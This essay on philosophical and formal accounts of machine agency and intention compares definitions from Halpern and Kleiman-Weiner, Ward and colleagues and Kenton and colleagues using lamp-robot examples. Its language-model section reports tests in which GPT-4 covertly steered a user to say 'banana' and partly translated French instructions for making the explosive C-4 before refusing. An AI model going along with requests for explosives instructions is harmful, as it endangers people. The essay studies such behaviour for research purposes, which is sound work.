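Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning from consequences can be enough for agency. He compares reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, with supervised learning, in which it learns to match given answers. Both methods meet a condition from the philosopher Fred Dretske, because they produce systems that have learned to respond selectively to their inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for. It produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs, and Butlin counts only these systems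 as agents.

The case that a system acts on reasons is stronger when it uses a model of its environment to predict where each option would lead and chooses on that basis, because an engineer can then identify the part that functions as the belief. Suppose a robot has always used the right-hand switch to turn on a light, and an engineer edits its forward model to predict that only the left-hand switch will work. If the robot chooses by its predictions, it will reach for the left-hand switch at once, but if it merely repeats what worked, it will keep using the right-hand one, because the edit hasn't changed its record of rewards.

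A movement may not be intentional even when the right desire and belief cause it. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. A robot carrying a tray might likewise calculate that dropping it would save power, and the calculation might overload its processor and make the gripper open. The robot valued and predicted the result, and its prediction caused the movement. A comparator might even find that the outcome matched the prediction, but the robot did not drop the tray on purpose.

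Philosophers have proposed many repairs. One requires that the agent's movement be sensitive to conditions and to information about what the task needs, and another requires that the desire keep guiding the movement after starting it. If the tray had stuck to the gripper, a robot dropping it on purpose would have opened the gripper wider or shaken it, while the overloaded robot would have done nothing more. Engineers can run this kind of test, and the result depends on how the robot controls its movement, not on whether it later classifies the fall as its own doing.

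### Three formal definitions and one lamp

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a way to calculate whether an agent acts for the sake of an effect. Their agent assigns probabilities to different causal models of the world and a utility, a number for how good it would be, to each outcome. It intends an action if it had at least two options and no other had a higher expected utility. It intends to affect something by that action if another option would be at least as good were the same effect on that thing guaranteed anyway.

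Suppose pressing a switch lights a lamp and also alerts a burglar. A robot assigns a value of 10 to the lit lamp, −1 to pressing the switch, and 0 to alerting the burglar.

| | Utility of pressing | Utility of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Normal case | 9 | 0 |
| Lamp will be on whatever the robot does | 9 | 10 |
| Burglar will be alerted whatever the robot does | 9 | 0 |

If the lamp will be on anyway, the robot does better by waiting, so it pressed in order to affect the lamp. Pressing is still better if the burglar will be alerted anyway, so alerting him was a side effect. Waiting is also better if both outcomes are certain, but the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that makes waiting better, which contains only the lamp.

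The definition identifies what the agent was trying to affect, which can differ from what it was trying to achieve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer because nothing else could save him, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend him to die.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an intention to cause a particular outcome in particular circumstances. Suppose a hidden timer lights the lamp on 20% of evenings. The expected utility of pressing is still 9, and that of waiting is now 2. Guaranteeing the light on the other 80% of evenings would be enough to make waiting at least as good as pressing. The robot intentionally causes the light on those evenings, but not on the timer's evenings, because the lamp would have come on anyway.

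Ward and colleagues use a similar case to criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate definition of intending to bring about a particular outcome. A recommendation algorithm tries to maximise how long a user watches. It does best when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether that happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends to bring about watching only when the user is asleep, whereas under Ward and colleagues' definition it intends this only when its recommendations make a difference to how long the user watches.

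They also prove that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome in their sense, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. The belief "if I do this, that will follow" is therefore part of the agent's model, which can be wrong. A robot that believes a disconnected switch works can press it intending to light the lamp, even though a timer controls the lamp. In the reverse case, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but not intentionally, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

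Researchers can rarely read a system's causal model directly, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. This test doesn't require the system to have a causal model. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system makes the best choice after every change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

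*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents rather than intentions. An agent, under its definition, is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, but slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 by going right and 0.3 by going left. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left.

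For the lamp robot, an experimenter could rewire the switch so that pressing it keeps the lamp off, and give the robot a chance to learn this. The robot passes the test if it then stops pressing the switch.

| Definition | Test for the robot | Must it represent its action as a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Would waiting be as good if the lamp came on anyway? | Yes, in the causal models it considers possible |
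| Ward and colleagues, based on the agent's own model | The same, for this outcome in these circumstances | Yes |
| Ward and colleagues, based on behaviour | Does it change its policy when someone guarantees the light? | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Does it change its policy when pressing has a different effect? | No |

None of these definitions requires a concept of oneself. The two that require a causal model need only the agent's action in it.

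The behavioural tests also depend on what counts as a change of policy. Suppose a light sensor turns on a lamp whenever a room is dark. If someone guarantees light in the room, the sensor leaves the lamp off but still follows the same rule. By these tests, the sensor intends to light the room if a change in output counts as a change of policy, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Kenton and colleagues favour the strict reading. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so they don't count it as an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it. Similarly, they generally regard a reinforcement learner's training process as an agent, but not the fixed policy it produces.

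Ward and colleagues nevertheless apply their test to trained systems. In the video game CoinRun, a player runs through a level to collect a coin, normally at the far end. One trained program ran to the end even when researchers put the coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was nearby, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it had intended to get the coin. The test distinguishes what the two programs were pursuing, but if both had stopped learning, neither would normally be an agent in the stricter sense.

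### Testing a language model

Ward and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old. They told it to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. If the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. This pattern fits an intention to get the user to say "banana". The apple case is a useful control because it shows that mentioning any fruit was not enough to stop the hints.

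In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped translating once the user was certain to have that knowledge anyway. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about. It may also have led GPT-4 to give more weight to being harmless than to being helpful.

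With a language model, the experimenter guarantees an outcome by writing that it has happened, but the same words can also change much else. A useful further condition would have the user mention C-4 but say that they did *not* know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the mention of C-4 would have made the difference, not the guarantee. Ward and colleagues also assume that GPT-4 approximately meets the conditions under which their two definitions agree. They cite Richens and Everitt's theorem in support, but concede that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in this way.

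These tests concern a different sense of "meaning it" from the prefill experiment, which measured whether a word matched the model's earlier internal activity. A model can have "banana" ready to say without using it to achieve anything. The breakfast conversation tests what purpose the hints served.

Ward and colleagues limit their definition to the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from intentions for the future. They say their definition captures commitment because an agent chooses a whole policy, which fixes its later decisions. This is a weaker kind of commitment than Bratman had in mind. Suppose one robot decides at noon to turn on a lamp at dusk, and from then on saves battery power and turns down tasks elsewhere. Another recalculates its best action every second and also happens to reach the lamp at dusk. If a slightly better option came up in mid-afternoon, it would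 divert the second robot but not the first. Both could press the switch with the intention of lighting the room, but only the first had settled on doing so at noon. To detect this difference, a researcher would have to test how the robots respond to better options during the afternoon, not just what they do at the switch.

### Whose goals are they?

On Dennett's intentional stance, a machine has goals if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well, and there is no further question about whether it *really* has them. One worry is that too many things would then count as having goals. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it wanted to reduce the flow of water.

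The rock stops looking like an agent when someone widens the pipe, because it does nothing to compensate. Kenton and colleagues describe their definition as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one interprets Dennett. A follower of Dennett can accept it as an elaboration, because attributing a desire to the rock never improved anyone's predictions. The sizes of the rock and the pipe were enough to make them.

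John Searle's objection to machine intentions is more basic. He imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols, without understanding them. He argued that a computer is in the same position, and that its symbols have only derived intentionality, meaning that they are about something only because people interpret them that way, like the marks on a map. If he is right, the argument fails at the claim that the machine *represents* anything, because the robot's state is about the lamp only in its engineers' interpretation.

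Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, uses this distinction to explain why machines do not count as agents in the tradition of Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman. That tradition requires mental states that arise within the system, and Longin holds that no existing type of AI, including systems that learn, has them.

A robot's ability to detect its own effects gives Searle's opponents an argument. Nobody has to tell a learning robot which pixels belong to a lamp or which command affects them. Its internal state comes to track the lamp because it presses the switch, compares the result with its prediction and corrects the error. This connects the robot to the lamp itself, while the person in Searle's Chinese room has no such connection to the things the symbols refer to. Searle's defenders can reply that engineers still decided what the robot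 should predict and what would count as an error. The robot's history makes it less natural to call its intentionality derived, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that no amount of causal connection adds up to meaning.

Enactive theorists, who explain minds through the way living things maintain themselves, object to the source of the machine's goals. In Barandiaran and colleagues' theory of minimal agency, as Longin summarises it, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, actively regulate its interaction with them, and do so according to its own norms. A single living cell can qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues are sceptical about artificial systems, but Longin argues that all AI systems meet the conditions.

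His argument is weakest on norms. He writes that the system must generate them itself, but then counts AI systems as meeting this condition because people program them to minimise errors or maximise rewards. The condition seems to exclude goals that somebody else programmed. He also infers that any program built to interact with its environment must be able to distinguish itself from that environment, but a spring-loaded door closer interacts with its environment without making this distinction. A working sense of agency would be better evidence that a robot can distinguish itself from its environment, because it separates what the robot causes from what it doesn't, but it would not give the robot norms of its own.

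However, an agent can act intentionally on a goal that someone else gave it. An employee who turns on the lights because the manager said so still turns them on intentionally. An enactive theorist can answer that the employee adopted the instruction for reasons of their own, such as keeping a job, and that these reasons matter because the employee's life can go well or badly. A robot loses nothing if it fails to light a lamp, which is a good reason to doubt that the goal matters to the robot. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the robot pressed the switch in order to turn on the light, which is all that the formal definitions require.

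Longin proposes that agency comes in degrees. He argues that the demanding theories exclude every machine and the permissive ones include nearly everything, so neither can separate a robotic vacuum cleaner from a more capable system. A scale avoids having to choose a single threshold for agency, but it leaves open where on the scale intentions begin.

Recent work has not produced agreement. Wong (2025) complains that many researchers assume artificial systems are agents that can act, without asking how this is possible. In the master's thesis *An Eye for an 'I'*, Miller (2025) accepts that some AI models are low-level agents but argues that agency requires a sense of embodiment, because agents must be able to sense and change the world around them. An assistant that reads a calendar and sends emails arguably does both without an ordinary body, so whether it meets Miller's requirement depends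 partly on what counts as a body.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. The definition is meant to allow for machines. It would exclude the babybot but include a robot that can work out what would happen if it pressed or waited. But it refers to the outcomes of the agent's *actions*, so it doesn't answer Wong's question about what makes a robot's movement an action. It also doesn't specify how the agent uses its models. A robot could predict the result of every option and then choose by coin toss, and it would not have intended the result it got.

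### Blame, consciousness and moral standing

Intention matters to ethics partly because people use it to assign blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate ingredients of moral responsibility. In their theory, the degree of blameworthiness depends on how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, and it is lower if the alternative was burdensome. The lamp robot certainly alerts the burglar if it presses and certainly doesn't if it waits, and waiting is less burdensome. Its degree of blameworthiness for alerting him is therefore 1, the maximum, although it did not intend to alert him. They do not always use the agent's own beliefs in this calculation. A doctor who never read a warning about a drug's side effects may be to blame for a death that he thought impossible. By the same reasoning, a poor sense of agency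 would not necessarily excuse a machine, if machines can be to blame at all.

Whether a machine deserves moral consideration for its own sake is a different question, and consciousness is relevant to it. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others list a model of how a system's outputs change its inputs as a possible indicator of consciousness. A robot's forward model is a simple version of this.

An indicator is a reason to think consciousness somewhat more likely, but it doesn't establish that a system with such a model feels anything, or that a system without one does not. Its strength as evidence depends on how common it is among systems that are not conscious. Suppose someone gives a robot a 1% chance of being conscious, and thinks 90% of conscious systems and 30% of other systems would have such a model. Finding one in the robot would raise the probability to about 3%. If 90% of non-conscious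 systems had one too, the probability would stay at 1%. Nobody knows the real figures, but engineers can build a forward model into a very simple machine, which suggests the model alone is weak evidence. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body will give it hardly any weight.

Consciousness may also not be enough for moral standing. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. He regards it as arguably sufficient, and possibly necessary, for being owed moral consideration. As a starting point, he suggests that such experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. A forward model does not do this, because it predicts the same light from the same press whether the robot seeks light or avoids it.
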